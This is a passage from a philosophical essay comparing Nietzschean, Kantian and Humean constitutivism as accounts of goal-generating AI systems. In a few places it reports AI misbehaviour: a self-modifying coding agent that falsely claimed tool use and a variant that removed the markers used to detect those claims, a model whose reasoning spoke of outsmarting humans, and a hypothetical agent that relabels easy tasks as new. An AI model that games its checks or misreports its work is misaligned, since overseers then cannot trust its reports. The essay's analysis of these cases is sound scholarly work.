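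Silk's suggested repair counts a value as conflicting with the will to power only if the two clash in a large enough range of circumstances. The value of human life would probably pass this test, because people who refrain from murder still have many other challenges available. But Fred's values might pass it too. The repair lets ordinary people keep their objection to murder without giving Fred a reason to adopt it.

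The block-stacking robot is worse off than Fred in one way, because it has no values besides its objective. A pro tanto reason is harmless only if the agent has other reasons that can outweigh it. A generator that scores goals by difficulty alone has no other reasons, so engineers must add a separate restriction if they want it to avoid harmful or pointless goals.

### Filters for worthwhile goals

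Researchers first ran into this problem with trivial goals, such as pushing a block slightly further than before. Many of these goals are learnable, so an agent that chooses goals by learning progress alone may practice them a lot.

In *OMNI* ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness"), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed a filter for the tasks a program practises. Their system estimates which tasks the program can currently learn, then uses a language model to pick out the interesting ones, given what the program can already do. They reasoned that language models learn human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. Programs that practised tasks meeting both conditions learned better than those that selected tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

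In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model writes the code for new simulated environments and their reward functions, such as an obstacle course and a score for crossing it. A language model also compares each new task with similar ones in an archive of earlier tasks to judge whether it adds anything interesting.

The division of labour resembles Katsafanas's. Learnability plays roughly the part of the will to power, and the filter for interest plays the part of the other values. Like Katsafanas, the engineers get the second component from human culture. But they don't need to explain its authority, because they need it only to improve learning, whereas Katsafanas wants to show what people have reason to do. If the filter had learned from the writings of people who shared JoJo's values, it might rank cruel tasks highly, and a score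 for learnability would not correct that ranking.

Interest is also a poor guide to harm, since an ingenious fraud would easily pass a test of interest that the chicken-wing contest might fail. A system that can act outside a simulation therefore needs a further check on how pursuing its goals would affect other people.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman discussed this need in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), describing a tension between control and creativity. People value open-ended systems because the results are surprising, but surprising results are hard to check in advance. A list of forbidden goals covers only the dangers people have thought of, while a list of permitted goals gives up much of the open-endedness. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that the risks remain underexplored. Because such a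 system keeps changing and builds on its own earlier products, passing a safety test today may be little evidence that it will be safe after another month of learning.

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero sometimes produced worrying reasoning. In one example, while writing a problem, it described its aim as outsmarting both intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This is weak evidence that the model had any such aim, since it was rewarded for writing difficult problems and its training text contained plenty of boasting. But it does show that checking whether a program runs and gives consistent outputs does not screen the reasoning behind it.

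The other case comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the useful variants. The agent sometimes claimed to have used software tools when it hadn't, so the researchers scored variants on how well they avoided such false claims. One variant got a high score by removing the markers used to detect false claims. If a system can modify its own goal filter, or earns reward for getting past it, the filter becomes another obstacle for it to overcome.

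## Does this account fit goal-generating AI better than Kantian self-legislation?

An engineer who adds a filter for harmful goals decides what a system may pursue, just as she did when she wrote its objective. Kantians would say that such a system doesn't govern itself, however difficult its goals are, because an autonomous agent acts on a law it gives itself. If they are right, Katsafanas's account may make goal-generating AI look more self-directed than it is. But the Kantian theory also has to account for these systems, and it starts from people who reflect on their desires.

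### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard's version of constitutivism begins with such a person. She wants to go for a walk and also wants to carry on working, and she wonders which desire to act on. Schafer, in *Constitutivism about Reasons*, quotes Korsgaard's description of this moment, when the impulse "doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem". In a version based on Katsafanas's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

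1. A self-conscious agent can stand back from her motives and ask whether to act on them.
2. To answer, she needs a principle of choice, such as "I'll act on whichever desire is strongest" or "I'll do the honourable thing".
3. A movement is her action only if we can attribute it to her as a unified whole.
4. We can do so only if the principle she acts on unifies her.
5. The categorical imperative is the only principle that fully unifies an agent.
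6. So the categorical imperative is the constitutive principle of action.

Step 3 excludes a sneeze, which happens in a person but isn't something she does. Someone who always acts on her strongest desire illustrates the idea behind step 5. She may start a novel on Monday, abandon it for a business on Tuesday, and by Friday have undone most of her week's work. A principle she could will for everyone would hold from one day to the next.

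A miser who always does whatever makes him the most money doesn't work against himself, but his principle isn't a moral one. To exclude this principle, a Kantian can use an argument that Korsgaard (2024) reconstructs in *How We Can Be Free*. A rational will can't regard itself as determined by anything outside it, which Kant calls an "alien cause". But the will is itself a kind of cause, so it must have some law by which it decides what to do. Since this law can't come from outside, the will must be its own law.

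Korsgaard uses what she calls the Content Argument to explain what the law requires. If the rule against insincere promises rested on God's commands, it would bind only those who have to obey God. A law for every rational being can't depend on such a condition, and once we remove all the conditions, only the universal form of a law remains. The categorical imperative therefore requires us to act on principles that have this form. The miser's principle depends on a condition, his love of money, so a Kantian can say that this love controls him, even if he pursues money efficiently.

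Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "universal form". A principle can have it because it could be a law for all rational beings, or because it must be one. Many goal generators follow the rule "Practise tasks you succeed at about half the time". This could be a law for every learner, but nothing obliges every learner to follow it, so the categorical imperative would permit the rule but not require it.

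The six steps also have the gap that Katsafanas finds in Korsgaard's theory, because step 4 requires only some unity, while step 5 is about full unity. Even the rule of following one's strongest desire produces some unity, so many principles other than the categorical imperative would satisfy step 4.

Schafer objects to starting from reflection on our desires. Someone deciding whether to go for a walk usually thinks about the weather and her deadline instead. If reflection is mainly about what to do, it more likely aims at understanding than at the unity of the self. Schafer still thinks autonomy accompanies understanding, but he denies that rationality primarily aims at autonomy.

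### Heteronomy

Katsafanas calls constitutivist theories Humean if they start from an aim and Kantian if they start from a principle. Kantians avoid starting from aims because they regard aims, and the motives that go with them, as external to the will. On their view, a person who acts on an aim she merely finds in herself is heteronomous, meaning that something outside her will governs her.

Korsgaard's example of a person who isn't autonomous is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. As *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* recounts, Harriet lets Emma Woodhouse guide her instead of following principles of her own. She turns down a farmer she likes because Emma thinks he is beneath her. On the Kantian view, a violinist who picks a hard sonata because the will to power moves her is in much the same position, because a drive guides her instead of her own principles.

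Replying that the will to power is inescapable wouldn't help Katsafanas, since Harriet would be even less free if she could never get away from Emma. His account of agential activity gives him a better reply. The violinist may approve of her liking for difficulty and still approve of it after learning where it comes from, whereas Harriet might be angry to discover how Emma had influenced her. A Kantian will ask what produced the violinist's approval. If other drives produced it, they seem to be outside her will as well.

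But nobody chooses to be subject to the categorical imperative either. Korsgaard would answer that the imperative describes what willing is, so it isn't a law that the will finds and submits to. Katsafanas similarly takes the aim of overcoming resistance to be part of what it is for a drive to move someone. The charge of heteronomy therefore depends on whether people have a will separate from their drives.

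### Can anyone stand back from their motives?

Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, divides the Kantian picture of the will into three claims:

- **Suspension:** when a person reflects on her motives, she suspends their influence.
- **Inclination:** motives incline her without necessitating what she does, so she could have the same motives and choose differently.
- **Choice:** if she can do either of two things and chooses one, she will typically do it.

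He rejects the suspension claim when he defends agential activity, because motives influence reflection too. His example is a man who asks himself whether his jealousy is justified. The man's partner came home a little late and ended a phone call quickly, and his jealousy makes both facts seem damning.

He keeps the other two claims in a weaker form. On what he calls the triggering model, which he attributes to Kantians, a desire can't move a person until the will consents. On the vector model, which he attributes to Nietzsche, a decision is one more motive that adds its weight to the rest. Someone who wants ice cream, thinks about the calories and doesn't eat it seems to fit the triggering model. An alcoholic who decides not to drink, holds out for a while and then drinks fits the vector model better. The vector model can explain both cases, because a decision may be strong enough to defeat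 some cravings but not others.

Reflection can also change the motives themselves, usually slowly. A man who gives up his religion may take years to stop feeling ashamed of his sexual desires. Katsafanas therefore accepts that conscious thought has effects, and denies only that it operates independently of the person's motives.

This damages Korsgaard's view less than it first appears to, because her claim that we must act "under the idea of freedom" is about how people have to regard themselves while they deliberate. The jealous man has to ask whether the late arrival is evidence of anything. He couldn't answer that question with a reliable forecast that he will decide it is evidence. He can be committed to thinking about reasons in this way even if his jealousy always influences him.

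Katsafanas leaves open whether Kantians could accept his psychology and keep their ethics, though he reports that Nietzsche thought they couldn't. The psychology does make the categorical imperative harder to apply. The jealous man might sincerely will that everyone should confront a partner who deceives them. His principle passes the test, but he describes his partner's behavior as deception because he is jealous.

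### The block-stacking robot under both accounts

Suppose the robot's generator favours goals that the arm reaches about half the time, and the program can't reflect on this preference. Katsafanas's Nietzschean argument doesn't apply to the robot, because it covers only beings with drives and the robot has none. The inability to reflect may be less of an obstacle for his account than for the Kantian one, since he thinks the will to power is present in unreflective action too.

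According to Kohler (2021), Korsgaard is unhappy that Kant's framework doesn't count animals as agents. She proposes that efficacy and autonomy are standards for all action, including the actions of animals that don't knowingly try to meet them. An agent is efficacious if it brings about its end, and autonomous if its movements result from its own activity and not just from forces at work in it. An animal's movements must also respond in some way to how it represents the world.

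The robot's movements respond to the stored positions of the blocks, and it often builds the tower. Korsgaard could perhaps count this as low-grade action, like a spider's. But the robot can't formulate a principle, let alone ask whether everyone could act on it. So the robot may fit her wider theory of action, but it doesn't fit her account of self-legislation.

The Nietzschean account has a clearer advantage in explaining why the robot keeps setting new goals. An agent that seeks resistance has to set a harder goal once three-block towers become easy. The categorical imperative only tests principles that an agent already has some motive to adopt, and a robot that built the same small tower every day would not violate it.

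A Kantian could appeal to Kant's argument that people have a duty to develop their talents, because a rational being needs abilities for all sorts of possible ends. This is a good reason to keep learning, and it explains why someone might practise an unpleasant skill. However, it supports growth in capacities, not a search for resistance, so it is closer to the learning-progress rule than to Katsafanas's aim. It also concerns what agents ought to do. Explaining what the robot does requires a motive, and Katsafanas at least proposes one of the right kind. But the robot has this motive only because an engineer wrote a preference for difficulty into the generator.

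Neither account makes the robot's goals fully its own. The goal generator is inside the robot, which is enough for Sigaud and colleagues to call it autotelic. A Kantian will object that Harriet's opinions are inside her too, and that doesn't make them her own. The comparison with Harriet is even closer for a teachable agent, which sets itself the goal of building more towers after watching a person build one. Katsafanas would ask whether the robot approves of its motives, but it can't approve or disapprove of anything.

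Engineers could let the robot choose its own selection rule, perhaps by trying several for a week each and keeping the one that improved the arm most. The robot would then pick the rule, but it would do so using another rule that the engineers wrote. Adding more levels wouldn't help. Kantians think people can end this regress with a law that belongs to the will itself. If Katsafanas is right about motives, human choices also trace back to things that people didn't choose, and the difference between people and the robot is smaller than Kantians think.

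Both theories must also allow for defective action. Katsafanas attributes to the philosophers Peter Railton and Philip Clark the objection that constitutivism makes every action good. If all actions share some feature, and that feature is the standard of success for action, then every action succeeds. Constitutivists reply that an agent must aim at the standard to act but may fail to meet it, as a chess player may fail to reach checkmate. The robot can likewise miss its intended level of difficulty.

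The two accounts identify different faults. If a bug replaces the goal whenever the arm is halfway through a task, the arm lifts the green block, drops it, reaches for the red one and drops that too. Katsafanas can object that it never overcomes anything. Korsgaard can object that the robot's parts don't work as one agent, which seems closer to what has gone wrong. But Korsgaard has no objection to a well-coordinated robot that never attempts anything harder than two blocks, whereas Katsafanas can say that it barely pursues the aim of overcoming resistance.

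Katsafanas also objects that Korsgaard's test only sorts actions into legitimate and illegitimate ones, and doesn't rank the reasons for the legitimate ones. This matters for a goal generator because stacking three blocks and stacking four may both be permissible, and the program still has to choose between them.

Katsafanas and Korsgaard both want the standard of action to come from action itself, as the standard for chess moves comes from chess, so that an agent needs no further reason to accept it. But if an engineer rewrote the robot's reward, then on Katsafanas's view any reason that came from the old aim would disappear with it. For Korsgaard, the categorical imperative doesn't depend on a particular aim, so it would still bind the robot if it had done so before.

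This makes the Kantian account attractive to anyone who wants a machine's obligations to survive retraining. But the categorical imperative binds only rational wills. Korsgaard grants that people may doubt whether they are active rational beings, but answers that they must act under the idea of freedom and therefore have to think of themselves as bound. The robot doesn't act under any idea of itself, so this answer doesn't apply to it.

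### A system that can state its principles

A language-model agent is a better candidate for self-legislation. Suppose one writes its own coding tasks and keeps a file of principles, which it reads before choosing a task and can edit at any time. It then adds the line "Choose only tasks that teach me something new."

The agent has given itself a rule in the everyday sense, but Kantian self-legislation is stricter. If the agent can delete the rule whenever an easy task looks tempting, the rule doesn't bind it. For Kant, an agent's principles must be fit to serve as universal laws, and the agent can't repeal that requirement, so it isn't free to make and repeal rules at will. Being able to revise its principles counts in the agent's favour only if it revises them for good reasons.

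An agent can also act in accordance with a law without being motivated by it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) draws on Kant's distinction between legality, which concerns the form of interactions between agents, and morality, which concerns their internal motivations. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he is on camera meets the standard of legality but not that of morality.

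In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) argues that AI alignment is possible within a Kantian framework even if AI systems aren't moral agents. According to the University of Kansas article *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, she thinks current AI lacks practical judgement. But she thinks transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do an equivalent job in forming maxims, the principles on which an agent acts. This is a reasonable standard if we mainly want a system to behave well, but it doesn't settle whether the system has adopted the maxims it forms.

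Kantian writers differ over what else adoption would take. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes reflective self-consciousness as a unified standpoint from which a subject takes stands on how things are, evaluates those stands under norms of truth and value, and revises them for reasons. Jo, in *Can AI Will?*, argues that moral agency requires the ability to ascribe desires to oneself, and that the cognitive capacities in which AI already rivals people aren't what matters. The language-model agent comes closer to meeting Rousse's condition than Jo's. It may correct its file when someone points out a contradiction, which at least looks like revising for a reason. But writing "I want to learn" doesn't give it a desire to learn, and it can't correctly ascribe to itself a desire it doesn't have.

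Stating a principle is even weaker evidence when the principle came from someone else. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for an AI assistant, based on Aristotle's ethics, with an article headed "Deliberate Choice Rather Than Obedience". An assistant that follows this article only because its developers trained it to is still obeying them. The training may still lead it to choose for itself, just as some children who are told to think for themselves eventually do. The evidence that matters is how the assistant later behaves when its own judgement conflicts with its instructions.

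Researchers could test whether the agent has adopted its rule about new tasks by offering it a familiar task with a high reward and a new one with a low reward, to see whether the rule still guides its choice. They could remove the file and check whether the preference remains, or ask the agent to apply the rule to a kind of task it had never considered. They could also replace the rule in the file with its opposite, formatted as if the agent had written it. If the agent followed the new rule just as readily, the original rule's authority would come from its place in the file and not from anything the agent had decided.

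Even an agent that passed all these tests might not have a Kantian will, because the vector model describes its choices better than the triggering model. The sentence in the file is one input to the network, along with the task descriptions and the user's request, and training has shaped how the network responds to all of them. Suppose the agent picks the easy task 70% of the time without the sentence and 40% of the time with it. The sentence clearly affects the choice, but the agent doesn't have to approve the task under that principle before acting.

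Training can also influence how the agent interprets the rule. If the agent earned a lot of reward for quick successes, it may describe a routine task as new just because a variable has a different name. It would then follow its principle as it understands it, much as the jealous man responds to the evidence as he sees it. Katsafanas's criticism of Suspension seems right for this kind of system.

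That supports his account of willing, but not the will to power. Even in an agent that prefers easy tasks, a decision could be one influence among many. The language-model agent could also write "Always choose the easiest task" in its file and follow that rule consistently, so its ability to state and revise principles is no reason to think it seeks resistance.

The Kantian account is strongest when someone challenges the agent's choice. Suppose another agent needs the same computer and asks why this one should get it. "I seek difficult tasks" explains the request but doesn't justify it, since the other agent may seek them too. To settle the dispute, they need a principle that both could accept whichever of them gets the computer. Katsafanas can say that each has a reason to pursue its own aim, but the will to power doesn't determine how they should share. Unlike the block-stacking robot,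 language-model agents can at least produce and compare such principles.

Nietzscheans can reply that an agent concerned only with universal principles might never start a project. It would then have nothing to use the computer for, and so no dispute to settle. The Kantian account therefore still needs a source of ends, while the Nietzschean account still needs a way to settle conflicts between agents pursuing their ends.

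### Self-understanding and curiosity

Velleman's theory that action aims at self-understanding may fit these systems better than either the Nietzschean or the Kantian account, because researchers reward many learning programs for what they call curiosity.

Katsafanas sets out Velleman's argument roughly as follows:

1. A person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.
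2. The best explanation is that she wants to know what she is doing, and satisfies this desire by forming expectations about her actions that she then fulfils.
3. So having this desire among its causes is part of what makes something an action.
4. So action constitutively aims at self-understanding.

Someone who wants coffee understands what she is doing if she walks to the kitchen and fills a cup, but she would be baffled to find herself pouring the pot down the sink. On Velleman's view, her wish to know what she is doing therefore inclines her to fill the cup. She expects to fill it, and this expectation helps cause her to do so.

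The robot has something similar in its goal code, which describes a result that the policy then tries to produce. But in hindsight learning the algorithm changes the goal to match what the arm did, whereas Velleman's agents mostly change their behaviour to fit their expectations. The robot also lacks the desire he describes, because its reward depends on reaching the goal and not on knowing what it is doing.

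Curiosity in machine learning often means a reward for prediction error. The program predicts what its sensors will register next, and the reward may be

$$r = \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert^2$$

where *ŝ* is the prediction and *s* is what the sensors then register. Colas and colleagues class this as knowledge-based motivation, which concerns prediction. They distinguish it from competence-based motivation, which concerns control and rewards a program for reaching goals it has set itself. They add that methods using only knowledge-based motivation don't represent goals at all.

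Rewarding a program for prediction error works almost against Velleman's aim. His agents avoid doing things they wouldn't understand, while the program gets the most reward where its predictions fail. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction for a coin toss is 0.5, and it receives a reward of 0.25 on every toss however long it practises. A person tossing a coin understands what she is doing, even though she can't predict how the coin will land.

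This reward has a surprising connection with learnability. Suppose a program predicts whether the robot will reach a goal, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If its prediction is *q* and the true success rate is *p*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The best prediction is *q* = *p*, and the expression then becomes *p*(1 − *p*), which is learnability. A generator that prefers learnable goals therefore also chooses the goals whose outcomes are hardest to predict from their success rates. We can describe the formula as a search for resistance the robot can overcome or as a search for uncertainty about what it can do. The formula doesn't favour either description, which weakens any argument that learnability is specifically Nietzschean.

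Engineers could build something closer to Velleman's agent by rewarding a program for predicting its own behaviour correctly. Such a program might predict that it would stay still, and then stay still. On Velleman's account, people avoid this because they also want coffee, company and much else, and the desire for self-understanding only influences how they pursue these things. His theory therefore doesn't explain why a system should keep generating goals, since an agent that wanted only to make sense of itself might be content with a routine.

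MAGELLAN, the language-model agent that predicts its own learning progress, has a kind of self-knowledge, but it uses that knowledge to decide what to practise. The curiosity of most learning programs fits Schafer's view better than Velleman's, since Schafer thinks that rationality aims primarily at understanding the world. But the fit is loose, because Schafer thinks understanding includes knowing why and how something is true, and a program could predict which towers will fall without representing why they do.

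### A Humean alternative

Leffler's own proposal needs neither drives nor a Kantian will. On his Humean constitutivism, an action requires a belief and a desire that fit together in the right way. If a man wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen, we can explain why he walks there without supposing that he seeks resistance.

The Humean account fits the design of many learning systems quite well. A planning robot might predict what its movements will do and prefer some results to others, which gives it rough counterparts of belief and desire. If it also seeks difficult goals, we can explain this by a preference for learning and an estimate of which goals will teach it most. If an engineer removes that preference, the robot can still act. The account therefore also covers robots with random or switched-off goal generators, which don't have Katsafanas's aim of overcoming resistance.

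The Humean account gives a less interesting explanation of why an agent keeps setting new goals. Katsafanas tries to derive this behaviour from the nature of motivation, whereas a Humean adds another desire. For machines, however, adding a desire is close to what engineers do when they write a goal generator. The Humean explanation would be worse only if we had independent evidence that motives naturally lead agents to seek difficulty.

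Leffler also wants to explain reasons, and this part of his theory requires more of an agent. He holds that people's reasons depend on what ideally rational versions of themselves would desire. A rational person who judges that she ought to do something will also come to want to do it. If every ideally rational agent must have certain dominant desires, which take priority over all others, those desires provide reasons for everyone.

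Leffler takes this strategy from the philosopher Michael Smith, who argues that an ideally rational agent must want to support, and not interfere with, the exercise of her own rational capacities. Smith extends the argument to the rational capacities of others. Leffler prefers a version in which rationality directly requires the dominant desires, but he leaves open whether it does.

The block-stacking robot has no obvious ideal counterpart. A version with perfect knowledge of the blocks and the same reward would want the same things but pursue them more effectively. If we also gave it whatever desires rationality demands, it might have so little in common with the robot that its desires would seem irrelevant to what the robot has reason to do. The robot also can't judge that it ought to do anything, so it can't come to want something because of such a judgement.

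The language-model agent can at least write that it ought to choose a new task, and researchers can check whether it then becomes more likely to choose one. If Smith's argument works and the agent is rational in the relevant sense, the agent would have a reason not to manipulate a user into approving its next project, whatever its training had rewarded. The will to power does not give it this reason, because manipulating someone can involve overcoming a great deal of resistance.

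But a theorist can easily build too much into the idea of a fully rational agent. Katsafanas reports that Smith once tentatively proposed that rationality requires people to want as much happiness as possible. A machine might reason flawlessly about code and have no such desire. To show that the machine was irrational and not just lacking in benevolence, Humeans would need an argument that didn't assume rational agents are benevolent.
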